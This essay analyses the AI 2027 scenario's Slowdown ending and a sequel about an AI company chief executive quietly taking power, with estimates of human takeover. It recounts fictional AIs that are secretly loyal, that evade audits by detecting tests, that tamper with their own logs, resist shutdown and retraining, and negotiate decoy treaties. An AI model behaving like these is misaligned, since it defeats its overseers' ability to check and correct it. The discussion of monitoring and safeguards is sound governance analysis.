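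Competition makes a takeover harder, but even a one-month lead could be large. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. That would average nine months of progress per month, so a rival one month behind would have AIs nine months behind at today's pace. Competition between companies also doesn't stop access from becoming concentrated inside each one. Many employees now need the best models to do their jobs, but once AIs do the research, a chief executive could restrict those models to a few senior people, perhaps on security grounds, and demand unmonitored access for himself.

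### The President and the chief executive

In a footnote to the passage, the AI Futures Project imagines the President and the chief executive each using fear of the other as a reason to act first. Neither admits, even to himself, that he wants to take over the world. The chief executive plans to stop the President from claiming the AIs' loyalty and work out the rest later. The President would start with an executive order to "reassert democratic authority" and find a longer-term solution afterward.

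Each man has a valid concern about the other, since the chief executive is unelected and the President could demand the AIs' personal loyalty. Each also treats his own control as temporary but doesn't say how it would end.

Mutual distrust could lead to a power grab even if the President and the chief executive would both rather share power. Suppose the President values continued sharing at 80 points and seizing control first at 70, because he dislikes the idea and it might fail. If both try at once, he gets 30. If the chief executive acts while he waits, he gets nothing. If the President thinks the chief executive will wait with probability *p*, then waiting is worth 80*p* to him and acting is worth 70*p* + 30(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.75, so the President does better to act if he thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the chief executive is about to.

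The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how fear can reinforce itself. If the chief executive makes the same calculation, he has to consider that the President might act out of fear as well as ambition. Evidence that the President is nervous makes the chief executive more likely to act, which gives the President more reason to be nervous. Greater trust could lead both of them to wait. But trust wouldn't help if one of them valued sole control above sharing, say at 90 points, because he would then do better by acting, whatever he expected the other to do.

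Political scientists study the same problem between states. It is worst when defensive steps look like preparations for attack and when striking first brings a large advantage. Both conditions hold at OpenBrain. An executive order putting the AIs under the President's command would look the same whether he meant to protect democracy or to end it. The first person to get loyal AIs could use them to build more, so the loser might never recover.

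In real life, OpenAI's founders came to have this kind of suspicion about each other. Court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman include an old email to both men from Ilya Sutskever, who founded OpenAI with them. He wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which they worried Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create, so it would be a bad idea to set up OpenAI in a way that could let one of its own leaders become a dictator.

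If the footnote is right about how people think, it would be hard to prevent a coup by keeping obviously power-hungry people out of senior jobs. Davidson and colleagues likewise think a future dictator would most plausibly start by seeking more moderate power, perhaps believing that holding back would lead to catastrophe. In their story, Reeves thinks he is protecting the world from the Pentagon.

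### Why nobody acts

Nobody in the story launches a coup. The AI Futures Project attributes this to scruples, fear of betrayal, and the practical problem that plotters would have to deceive the alignment researchers, who are trying to save everyone's lives, including the plotters' own.

Safer-1's readable reasoning is another obstacle. An AI secretly working for the chief executive would have to think about his interests at some point, so people reading its reasoning would probably notice. OpenBrain adopted this design because it feared misaligned AIs, and protection against human plotters was a side benefit. This protection works only if somebody outside the plot reads the reasoning, and it does little against open control, where the AI has nothing to hide.

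Several of these obstacles are temporary. A plotter needs human allies only until AIs can do their jobs. He has much less reason to fear betrayal by the aligned Safer-2 than by its misaligned predecessor, Safer-1. He also needs the alignment team less once the AIs are aligned. It therefore probably makes sense for the ambitious members to wait, although under the committee's new rules any attempt to control the AIs will have to go through official channels.

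### Countermeasures

AI 2027 argues that a power grab is far from inevitable. If developers can align AIs to particular people, they can very likely also align them to the rule of law. They could test military AIs extensively to make sure they won't help with a coup. In a constitutional crisis where the law was unclear, the AIs could follow their best interpretation of it, or stay out and leave the dispute to the human military. AIs that do AI research could be generally obedient but refuse to help anyone secretly change the goals of future AIs.

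The passage suggests three safeguards for AIs that give political advice. Developers could publish the principles the AIs use to decide what to advise. They could share some capabilities widely, so that no faction had much better help than the others. And they could allow the most powerful capabilities to be used only while many people, assisted by their own AIs, were watching.

Davidson and colleagues recommend giving the public access to AIs' political and strategic advice wherever possible, since they doubt that doing so would be catastrophic. They don't recommend releasing AIs that can design weapons. With hacking, they would first use the AIs to repair the most important systems, then share the capability more widely. Until then, several people would have to review how it was used. If a capability is too dangerous for the public, the company could still give access to its board, many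 of its employees, outside auditors, legislators from more than one party and trusted foreign governments.

Their rules for weapons also go further than the passage. They say no one person should command too many autonomous weapons, which could mean dividing the weapons among many officers or requiring several people to approve an order. The military should buy from more than one supplier, and those suppliers should use AIs from different developers, since otherwise one developer's secretly loyal AIs might have designed all the weapons. Each weapon should have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation. More tentatively, they suggest banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, so that human soldiers would have to respond to any uprising.

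A powerful leader could try to remove these safeguards, and the AI Futures Project doesn't predict whether the attempt would succeed. It does expect many people to support the safeguards, if only because they fear someone else's power grab. Distrust between the President and the chief executive could help keep the safeguards in place. A President who can't be sure of getting control first has a selfish reason to accept a rule that stops both of them, provided he can check that the chief executive is following it. Davidson and colleagues add that leaders would find safeguards harder to remove once they were well established and reduced productivity only slightly.

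Even if AIs obey the law, someone has to decide what the law, or the Spec, means in unclear cases. Davidson and colleagues see dangers in every answer. If the AIs follow what the Spec's writers intended, the writers could have intentions that nobody else can see in the text. If the AIs rely on their own reading, somebody might find a loophole that the AIs accept. A committee could settle unclear cases, much as a court does. But people would stop obeying a court that claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, while AIs trained to defer completely to a committee would keep obeying it. Davidson and colleagues warn that such a committee could stage a coup itself.

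## Is the slowdown ending a good ending?

By 2030, most people in the Slowdown ending are richer, healthier and safer than they expected to be. They also live under a committee they know very little about, which controls the most powerful AIs. The AI Futures Project never reveals whether the committee gives up this power, so readers who want to know if the story ends well have to judge the committee without seeing its most important decision.

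### The 2028 election

In March 2028 the public mostly wants AI to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval rating is around −20%. The Vice President is campaigning for President on having kept the company from creating a dangerous superintelligence, but a project his administration helps run creates one a month later.

Safer-3, the committee's AI at this point, could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee members support different candidates, but they can all read each other's conversations with the AI, so none of them can get its advice in secret. They have to agree on a policy. Some think the sitting government should be able to ask which policies people want, since good answers would help the public as well as the President's party. Others reply that the same argument applies to the challengers. The committee gives both major parties equal access, which leaves out independents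 and smaller parties.

Some members favour this on principle. Others worry that whistleblowers would expose a committee that decided who won the election, and that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly. That fear is reasonable in early 2028, when human soldiers still far outnumber the robots and Congress could act on a leak, but it would be a weaker motive in 2032.

The contest still favors the Vice President, even with equal help for both candidates on speeches and strategy. In May, a smaller version of Safer-4, the new superintelligence, is released to the public with instructions to improve how people feel about AI. The public doesn't know about the instructions, according to a note by Kokotajlo and Lifland. Anger about AI is one of the Vice President's main problems, so a superhuman chatbot that reduces it helps him.

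The Vice President gains even more from a peace treaty with China, which the two countries' AIs negotiate in July. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and cares nothing for China. The two AIs divide up the resources of outer space, with most going to Safer-4, and write a second, more conventional treaty for the public. Safer-4 accurately reports the whole discussion to the White House, so American officials know about the real bargain before the election. Voters celebrate the public treaty without knowing it is a decoy. The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, leads by five points by September.

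The bargain will also be very hard to undo. The two AIs design a third, Consensus-1, which is built to keep enforcing the treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain the AI, and both countries begin replacing their chips with ones that can run only AIs of this kind. If Congress took control of the AIs a few years later, it would probably have to accept a division of space that no legislature had debated.

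The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AIs. The Vice President, who has told voters almost nothing about the committee, answers that Congress would be much too slow, and most of the public accepts this. The need for speed is a reason to let a small group make urgent decisions, but not to conceal its members or to deny Congress a vote on changes to the Spec, since those changes could wait a week.

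The Vice President wins the presidential election easily in November. An opposition victory might not have changed much, because a new President could presumably have replaced the officials on the Oversight Committee but not the technology executives.

### Life after the election

The AIs in government manage the loss of jobs so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced. By 2029 the world has fusion power, flying cars and cures for many diseases. A basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty, even in developing countries. Inequality grows enormously as billionaires become trillionaires, but even the richest rank below the few people who control the AIs.

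In the slowdown ending, almost all government revenue will soon come from taxing or nationalising AI companies. The AI Futures Project compares this to a poor country with giant oil fields. A government in that position barely needs its citizens' work or taxes. The forum post *AI 202X* describes this part of the ending as a warning about power grabs and human obsolescence. "Whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans," Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours.

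Most people rely on a superintelligent phone adviser that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly targets real crime. Some would call this system dystopian, but the AI's skill at public relations quiets much of the dissent.

Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China. The government's own AIs sabotage its efforts to suppress the protests, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to democratic elections. The American and Chinese AIs have been planning this for years. Similar events follow in other countries, which join a federal world government called the United Nations that is obviously under American control.

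People mostly run their own lives, but the government still decides some questions for everyone. Kokotajlo and Lifland's examples include who owns the resources in space, what rights digital minds should have, whether people may upload their brains and make unlimited copies, and what the state may keep secret indefinitely. They expect most people's lives to turn out very well in the long run, compared with what those people expected in 2025.

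### "So who rules the future?"

In the last part of the story, after 2028, the committee has hard power, meaning the ability to compel by force, but doesn't interfere much in democratic politics. The AI Futures Project argues that this can't last because people will eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand that it return that power to democratic institutions. The committee will then have to give way or use the AIs to subvert democracy.

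The argument depends on people finding out who runs the country. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that they will, because AI has become so cheap that anybody should be able to have a powerful one investigate. The committee could prevent this by allowing the public to use only AIs that hide the truth. But if it did so permanently, Kokotajlo and Lifland would count that as subverting democracy too.

People who found out might not demand anything. In September 2028 a vague answer satisfies most voters, and a year later they are much richer and have an AI on their phones that is good at public relations. They might learn exactly who controls the AIs and decide that they don't mind. The committee could then keep its power for a long time without confrontation or lying.

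In a confrontation, the committee might lose because its members disagree. Some may want power to be widely shared, and they could go to the press or Congress if other members plot against democracy. Congress would probably demand control of the AIs. It could do little if every AI in the government, the economy and the army opposed it, but the AIs wouldn't all be working for one side if the committee were divided. Once the dispute was public, some undecided members might not want to defend the less democratic position, and control could pass to Congress. The AI Futures Project would regard this as progress, because a larger group is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders, and control might spread from there to the public. If some legislators tried to keep control for themselves, others could delay them until the next election.

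The size of the committee therefore matters a lot. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of being willing to expose a plot, independently of the others. In a committee of 14, the chance that at least one would speak up is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%. In a committee of four, it is about 34%. These numbers are invented, and the real chance after a purge would be even lower, because the plotters would choose whom to keep.

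The committee might also hold on to power. Some powerful people have no moral objection to doing so, and they could purge or buy off the members who do. Members who accepted a larger share of power in return for cooperating could pass it on to other people. Kokotajlo and Lifland think enough such concessions could produce something fairly democratic, even if a few people kept far more influence than everyone else.

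Other committee members might cling to power out of fear. People who rise to the top have often done something illegal or unethical on the way. An executive who once bribed an official is fairly safe as long as the committee decides who may use the best AIs, and for what. But if everyone could use them, any journalist could ask one to search the old records.

Finally, seizing power would be unusually easy. The AI could recommend a nonviolent strategy with very little risk of failure, as it does in China. The country might still look like a democracy.

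The AI Futures Project considers both outcomes plausible and doesn't estimate the odds. It suggests that the main power struggle most likely took place in 2028, because Safer-4 could have foreseen all of this that year and was advising the people involved. By 2030 every committee member probably knows whether the committee's hold on power is secure, even if nobody outside does.

If so, the cured diseases and foreign aid of 2029 are weak evidence of who won. A committee that planned to hand over power would want people to prosper, but so might one that had secured permanent control, since prosperity would take few of its resources and keep people quiet. The mostly fair election in November 2028 is somewhat better evidence that the democratic side won, but a faction confident of controlling the AIs could have let people vote with little risk to its power.

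### How the authors judged it

In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project calls the last stage of this ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover" and says that the committee, "thankfully", uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. The summary is more definite than the story about both the takeover and how well it turns out. It also leaves out the possibility that the committee ends democracy.

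The full story closes with a reminder that it is "a forecast, not a recommendation". The AI Futures Project doesn't endorse many of the actions in either ending, and it thinks the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. It describes this ending as its best guess at how humanity could muddle through, with luck, rude awakenings, changes of course, a great deal of technical work, and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Only the last item concerns the committee. It implies that alignment isn't enough, and that the right people also have to win a power struggle that the story leaves out.

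The reminder also says that many people seem to be aiming for something like this ending, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, and invites them to publish their own ten-page scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland conclude in a note, from conversations with people at the leading companies, that most don't expect to need a slowdown. Those companies are arguably aiming for the Race ending, but with AIs that turn out to be aligned. That outcome would probably leave even fewer people in charge, because the merger that brings rival executives into OpenBrain happens only in the Slowdown ending.

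AI 2027 makes its harshest judgment in a footnote to the other ending, where it compares the committee to C. S. Lewis's "Conditioners." Lewis worried that later generations would have to live with whatever the Conditioners happened to want, whether or not the Conditioners were bad people. The committee could have the same effect when it decides what rights digital minds will have, even if it decides kindly.

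The team had tried to write an ending it could endorse but couldn't make it feel realistic. In that version, the leading American and Chinese projects would both stop after finding strong evidence of misalignment, sign a treaty, and spend one to twenty years or more solving the problem, with many parties sharing control of the AIs. Kokotajlo later called the ending they published instead a "terrifying path", according to a summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours. The summary connects this remark to developers pausing on their own at the last minute, so he may have meant the technical gamble more than the committee.

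Others have since described the ending more darkly than the scenario does. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's 2026 proposal for a better path, write that AI 2027 ended in extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". In the original ending, the committee might still give its power back.

### Doubts about the technical luck

Some critics think the Slowdown ending is too optimistic because they don't believe the AIs would be aligned. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the Race ending the only realistic path in the scenario. It says the Slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and is probably even less realistic than its authors think. MIRI doesn't object to hopeful scenarios as long as readers know they are reading one.

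Several steps in the story could qualify as miracles. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4. After catching it, OpenBrain needs only until January to find a training method that instils the right goals. People can read Safer-2's reasoning but not all of Safer-3's, so they rely on Safer-2 to tell them whether Safer-3 is safe. Each later AI vouches for the next in the same way. By April some researchers are begging for more time, but they don't get it. An error at any of these steps could lead to the Race ending.

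In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the pseudonymous blogger SE Gyges complains that the slowdown is far too small, because AI research on the supposedly safe path moves only slightly more slowly than on the path where everyone dies. The story supports this, since OpenBrain has a superintelligence six months after the vote to slow down. But the complaint is about the characters' choices, which the AI Futures Project doesn't endorse either.

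Sergey makes the opposite criticism in *LessDoom*. He thinks the scenario leaves out the main drawback of an American slowdown, which is that Chinese companies might win. Neither ending explores that possibility, and he is right that the scenario should have included it. But the scenario does take some account of the risk, because without the November merger the slowdown might have failed in the way he describes. The concentration of power in this ending is therefore partly a consequence of making the slowdown feasible.

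Sergey also predicted that most readers would ignore the disclaimers, since a document with one ending in abundance and another in extinction looks like a recommendation of the first. He summed up the good ending as "abundance and democracy everywhere". That fairly describes the events of 2029 and 2030 but omits the closing passage, in which the committee might end democracy permanently.

Doubts that alignment would work have little bearing on whether the committee should rule. Someone who agrees with MIRI will think the committee is unlikely ever to get an obedient superintelligence, and so will worry less about it ruling than someone who expects alignment to be easy.

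### Doubts about who rules

Gyges also objects to the ending's politics. The blogger argues that if the authors believe an AI company might achieve world domination, they should have made this the main subject instead of burying it. A commenter who signs as S.K. replied that the authors devote two whole passages to power grabs and to who rules the future. Both are partly right. The passages are detailed and frank, but S.K. describes them as collapsed sections, so readers had to click to open them. Someone who followed only the main story would see the committee formed, the election won and a new age begin.

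The other political objection in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* is that the story is slanted towards the United States. Only an American AI turns out to be aligned, so making AI safe and making sure America wins become the same goal. The Race ending partly answers this objection, since an American AI helps to kill everyone there. In the Slowdown ending, however, every government that falls does so to America's benefit. One commenter on Sergey's post was about 50/50 on whether China would do more harm than the United States with an obedient superintelligence.

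This objection also applies to the hopeful version of the closing passage. If the committee hands control to Congress, it gives a say to Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. In March 2028 the committee members ask whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, but they put off answering. The passage suggests that power could keep spreading after it reaches Congress, but its examples concern American institutions, and Congress would have an obvious reason to stop there.

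The argument for calling this a good ending with a serious flaw is that the alternatives are worse. In the other branch everyone dies, and in this one the United States and China come close to war. Compared with that, a committee that ends poverty and holds elections is a very good result. The members could have rigged the 2028 election and voted not to, and no single person controls the AIs. Unlike extinction, the committee's rule might not be permanent. Its members might change their minds, and democracy could return without a revolution if the committee were divided and one member talked.

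That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI Futures Project believes the committee could probably lock in its power indefinitely. Only the committee and, for a while, anyone still able to threaten it could reverse course.

Those who see a benevolent coup would point out that the election was fair because the committee allowed it to be. Voters had no way to remove the committee, and the candidate who proposed something close to that lost to a man who wouldn't explain what the committee was. People in 2029 live well because those in charge want them to, and they would have little protection if that changed. China's government has a large security apparatus and its own AI, yet Safer-4's successors help overthrow it without bloodshed. The same AIs already work throughout the American government and could overthrow it too.

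In 2028, the committee was a dangerous concentration of power that outsiders could still have broken up. The word "coup" doesn't quite fit, because the committee didn't overthrow anyone and got its power through official steps that the President approved, though some of those steps were legally doubtful.

By 2029 the description fits better. Kokotajlo and Lifland's test is whether the committee deceives the public about its power and permanently denies people an honest AI. The chatbot has secret instructions, the public has seen only a decoy treaty, and the phone advisers avoid certain topics. Any of these could be temporary, and if they are, the committee passes the test. But to find out, a citizen would have to ask the adviser on her phone, and the committee decides what it may tell her.

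## How likely is a human takeover if the AIs stay obedient?

Neither ending of AI 2027 puts one person in charge. In the Race ending, no human controls the AIs. In the Slowdown ending, the government intervenes at OpenBrain early enough that the chief executive gets only one seat on the committee. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a sequel the AI Futures Project published in October 2025, describes a scenario in which OpenBrain's chief executive uses aligned AIs to become dictator in all but name. Members of the team put the chance of a CEO doing this at between 2% and 20%, assuming misaligned AIs don't take over. In November 2026, nonplus gave a broader estimate of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Both figures are informed guesses about different outcomes.

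### The chief executive's quiet takeover

By July 2027 OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of superhuman coders, and its chief executive expects the government to notice soon. He fears that officials will nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or use its AIs for their own political ends. He founded OpenBrain to cure cancer and fix the climate, but he also likes being in control, so he wants to keep the government out for both idealistic and ambitious reasons. He has private access to a version of Agent-3 that refuses no requests and keeps no logs, and he asks it whether the company's AIs could become secretly loyal to him.

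In August he tells it to go ahead. He gets past OpenBrain's internal monitoring, which the company set up mainly to catch spies and hackers, and nobody else learns what he has done. He hasn't decided what the loyal AIs are for. He thinks it's better to have them now and work out later whether to use them.

From then on, Agent-4 appears to follow the Spec but secretly works for the chief executive. When the White House creates its Oversight Committee later that year, he loses his special access and becomes one voter among several, but this makes no difference. A few committee members consider seizing more power. Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks, then passes its loyalty to its successor, Agent-5. The committee is created in October in AI 2027, so a difference of about two months determines whether a committee or one man runs the world.

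The American AI companies then merge in early 2028, much as in the Slowdown ending. The rival executives distrust OpenBrain's chief executive, some because of old quarrels. They insist that their own AIs examine Agent-5 for hidden loyalties, and the government agrees. Agent-5 is far more capable than its examiners and can detect when it is being tested, so they find nothing. The rivals still aren't convinced, but they are somewhat envious, and officials attribute their suspicions to that.

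By late 2028, Agent-5 works throughout the economy and the government. It writes speeches and gives career advice for all ambitious people, but does both better for the chief executive and his allies. It also nudges social media in his favour. One of his friends wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser.

He replaces the President's advisers one at a time with people loyal to him, until he resembles a Japanese shogun, who held the real power while the emperor kept the title. The AI Futures Project thinks he could probably stage a coup, through the military or public opinion, but would have no reason to. China's diplomats negotiate with him first and shake hands with the President afterwards. The public finds out gradually, and people joke about his dominance before they accept it as fact. Most people live well under him, but the team warns that a real dictatorship of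 this kind could be much worse, with a harsher police state or even genocide.

This story follows one of the routes in AI 2027's "Power grabs" passage, the one that is both secret and political, from beginning to end. The AI Futures Project lists the four assumptions that let one man take over without being stopped. First, the company solves alignment in time, so its AIs have the goals that their developers intend. Second, checking an AI's goals remains harder than instilling them, so nobody catches the plot. Third, one company and one country have a commanding lead. Fourth, the head of that company is hungry for power and takes his chance.

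### Goals that can be set but not checked

The first two assumptions are in tension, as the team admits. If researchers can't tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how they could make sure it has the right ones, because they couldn't find out which training methods work. They might test the methods on weaker AIs, whose goals they could still check, and hope that the methods also work on stronger ones. That could happen, but it would take luck, and many safety researchers expect problems at this step.

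The tension can be resolved if the second assumption holds because of an institutional failure, where good tests exist but nobody runs them on the right model at the right time. OpenBrain's failure looks mostly like this, because the company had put speed ahead of security for years. This explanation makes the scenario more consistent but also easier to avoid, because better management could prevent a plot that depends on carelessness.

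According to the AI Futures Project, this combination of beliefs is nonetheless fairly common in the field, especially inside the leading companies. Safety researchers at those companies tend to be more pessimistic about the first half, that the AIs will stay obedient, and the team thinks it may well be false. If it is, the chief executive gets an AI with aims of its own, and the scenario leads to the Race ending.

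One reader asked whether it might be easier to align a superintelligence to one person than to something as vague as liberal democracy, which would give would-be dictators a technical advantage. The AI Futures Project replied that aligning an AI to a single person probably already requires solving the hard part of the problem, and that nobody knows how to do it. On this view, a would-be dictator needs nearly the same breakthrough as a well-intentioned company, and would get it at about the same time.

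The team leaves it to readers to judge how doubtful the fourth assumption is. It requires less than it seems to, because in August 2027 the chief executive only wants to avoid being pushed aside, not to rule the world. He becomes megalomaniacal later, when he already has the power and an AI that makes him popular.

### Rivals a month behind

The assumption that one company dominates is the easiest to compare with the real world, and it is currently false. Cotra wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Rivals that close might expose a plot, or at least have AIs good enough to resist one.

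The AI Futures Project explored closer competition in its early 2026 scenario, in which two companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, trail OpenBrain by a month. The other large change is that the misaligned Agent-4 fights back when it is about to be shut down. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent, so competition alone doesn't explain what goes differently.

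At first competition does harm. The companies rush their AIs to market, and one of NeuroMorph's models kills four intensive care patients by removing a rarely used safety check from hospital software to make it faster. But having three companies also allows for three approaches. NeuroMorph responds to the deaths by raising the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris keeps its AI's reasoning readable by people for longer than the others do, even though this makes its AI slower, and then uses NeuroMorph's research to build a faster model without making it deceptive. By the autumn, Elaris has a mostly aligned AI, unlike OpenBrain's Agent-4.

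In October the President orders the leading AIs of the two companies to examine each other. Elaris's model becomes confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers. The human experts find the results ambiguous, because Agent-4 is cleverer than Elaris's model and has tampered with its own logs. But they think Agent-4 is more likely misaligned than not, and the President has it shut down on that basis.

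The chief executive's rivals tried the same safeguard in the CEO scenario and found nothing, but OpenBrain's lead there was three to six months, compared with one month here. Both results are the writers' choices, and the hidden goal here belongs to the AI instead of a person. Still, the comparison shows how much the chief executive's success depends on the assumption of a long lead. At the pace of research in these stories, an examiner that is a month behind may find something, while one that is half a year behind can't understand the system it is examining.

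However, the three rivals become one project under one committee in less than a year. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph in October. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The closest American allies get votes on a few of the most important decisions, which is more than outsiders get in AI 2027.

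The ending also resembles the original's. The escaped Agent-4 and its Chinese ally threaten war, and the United States gives them three-quarters of outer space to avoid it, in a deal known only to the highest levels of the government. Decades later, there is an American-led world government. The scenario's author hadn't planned to end so close to the original, tried two other endings that ran into problems, and couldn't say whether the similarity reflected a lack of imagination or something about the world. Close rivals seem to make rule by one chief executive less likely without doing much to prevent rule by a small group.

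Cotra gives another reason not to rely on them. Once AIs do most of the research, a small lead in time could become a huge lead in capability. At the fast pace Davidson considers possible, a three-month lead would equal more than two years of progress at today's rate. Cotra writes that people might then have to rely on Claude, Anthropic's model, to protect them from Claude. She adds that the leader could keep its best AI to itself and design weapons that threaten the US military.

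Cotra thinks it would also be hard for a government to keep several companies precisely level. A closer race would leave each company less time for alignment, so a policy meant to prevent a human dictator could contribute to an AI takeover. She prefers two rules that don't depend on how close the race is. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally. They would also have to train their AIs to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. A third party would check compliance with both rules. Under the first rule, the chief executive would not have had the private assistant that made his plot possible, or his rivals would at least have had one just as good.

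### Whether the government would notice

The most common reason for doubting that a company could take over a country is that companies lack the armies, courts and police that countries have. For this reason, nonplus assigns only about 8% to routes led by company leaders alone, and also expects a government to notice when a company grows too strong.

The CEO scenario accepts half of this argument. Its government has the power to stop OpenBrain and uses it, taking over the company's decisions and removing the chief executive's privileges. A growing company with a private army would alarm any President, but the government fails here because OpenBrain's AIs appear as obedient to the committee as they would if they were loyal to it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what officials could find out, and how early.

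The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about this than its scenario suggests. It believes that a suitably concerned government should be able to prevent insiders from making AIs loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. That seems right, if only because potential plotters are known people in known jobs who can be watched, while misaligned goals can emerge without anyone wanting them. The team would start with transparency, so that the government and the public learn early what is happening inside the companies. By the time AIs can hide their goals and align their own successors, it wants tamper-proof oversight of every employee, including the chief executive. It would also require the AIs that companies use internally to follow the Spec, and design the monitoring in independent layers so that no single human or AI understood all of it.

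In autumn 2026, the American government was still some way from this. At a White House lunch on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the document recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. This arrangement offers little protection against a chief executive, who has more influence over his board than over anyone else who might check on him.

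Two weeks later, the US government took a step in the other direction. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that its Super Intelligence Force had met for the first time, commissioned a study of AI risks, including loss of control of models, and started work on a system for reporting incidents. Incident reports would help officials notice AIs that misbehave, but they would help less against the plot in the scenario, because a secretly loyal AI causes no incidents until its owner wants one.

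Speed is another difficulty. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, told Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities. She doubts they will simply carry over to a world in which somebody commands a vast, fast AI workforce. A government might have only two months to stop a company, when it could certainly do so given a year.

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar also describes a takeover that no government would try to stop. AI makes the country rich, the candidates who offer voters the most generous benefits win, and people are content. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes. Nobody breaks the law in an obvious way, so a President would never send in the army. The CEO scenario has a similar outcome, although its chief executive has to commit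 a crime to bring it about.

Finally, a government strong enough to stop a company can take the company's place. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and expects the executive branch to greatly influence what the AIs are aligned to. He finds this worrying too. Governments' strength is a good reason to lower the estimated chance of a takeover by a chief executive, but it is also a reason to raise the estimate for heads of government, who nonplus thinks account for most of the danger.

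### Whether he could trust his own AIs

A would-be dictator also has to worry that his own AIs are deceiving him. The AI Futures Project points out that a takeover by a man with aligned AIs would look basically the same from outside as one by misaligned AIs that were using him. He can't find out which it is by asking the AIs, and he can't inspect their goals either. The scenario only works because nobody can, since auditors could otherwise catch him. The team suggests that he would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead, and hopes that this will deter people.

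How much the risk of betrayal by their own AIs deters leaders from seizing power depends on what they expect to keep if they wait. Suppose a chief executive values ruling the world at 100 points, his present position at 80 and betrayal by his AIs at 0. He should act only if he is more than 80% sure of their loyalty. If he believes the government is about to take his company away, waiting might be worth only 40 points, and he should act if he is more than 40% sure. These numbers are invented, but OpenBrain's chief executive is in the second situation in August 2027, and fear of losing control makes a gamble he would have refused a year earlier look reasonable.

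The deterrent is also weakest for the people it most needs to deter. Someone who thinks alignment is hard will be afraid of his own AIs. But according to the team, it is fairly common at the leading companies to believe that alignment will work even though it will remain difficult to check, and an executive who believes this will be much less afraid. He would probably also discuss the plan with an AI, which would have a strong reason to reassure him if it had goals of its own.

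If he is wrong about the AIs' loyalty, everyone else is no safer, because misaligned AIs would have the access he gave them and he would have weakened the monitoring that might have exposed them. Uncertainty about loyalty therefore lowers the chance of a lasting human dictatorship more than it lowers the chance of a disaster.

### What the estimates measure

The 2% to 20% range reflects disagreement within the team, running from the lowest individual guess to the highest. It covers only takeovers by chief executives, and the team says the probability is higher if takeovers by several conspirators are also counted. The team is unsure whether a group is more likely to succeed than one person. A larger group can reach more of the company's systems and leaves fewer people to blow the whistle. But powerful AIs may make human allies unnecessary, and many of today's best-known authoritarian regimes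 look more like one-man takeovers than conspiracies.

The range also applies only if there is no AI takeover. To get an overall probability, multiply it by the chance that misaligned AIs don't take over:

P(CEO dictatorship) = P(no AI takeover) × P(CEO dictatorship, given no AI takeover)

If we assume, for illustration, a 50% chance of AI takeover, the overall chance of a human takeover ranges from 0.5 × 2% = 1% to 0.5 × 20% = 10%. With an 80% chance of AI takeover, the range is 0.4% to 4%, and with a 20% chance it is 1.6% to 16%. Other things being equal, people who think AI takeover is more likely should therefore think human takeover is less likely.

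The chance of a human takeover may also depend on how hard alignment is. The AI Futures Project thinks a CEO takeover is less likely if alignment is so hard that only a government-coordinated slowdown can solve it, because officials would then be monitoring the companies from inside. Someone pessimistic about alignment may expect most worlds that avoid AI takeover to be like this. If so, they should choose a figure near the bottom of the 2% to 20% range before multiplying, which would lower the result further.

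nonplus makes different assumptions: that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so AIs reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Given both, nonplus estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Routes involving only company leaders account for about 8 of those 23 percentage points. Routes involving a head of government account for more than half, or at least 12 points.

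The two largest routes to a human takeover are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading company. AI 2027 comes close to the second but never shows the first, because China's AI stays behind and is misaligned. The CEO scenario doesn't show the first route either, although its closing notes mention the heads of state of the United States and China as other possible dictators. One reader asked the team for a version with a President in place of the CEO. If nonplus is right about where the risk lies, that would be the more useful story.

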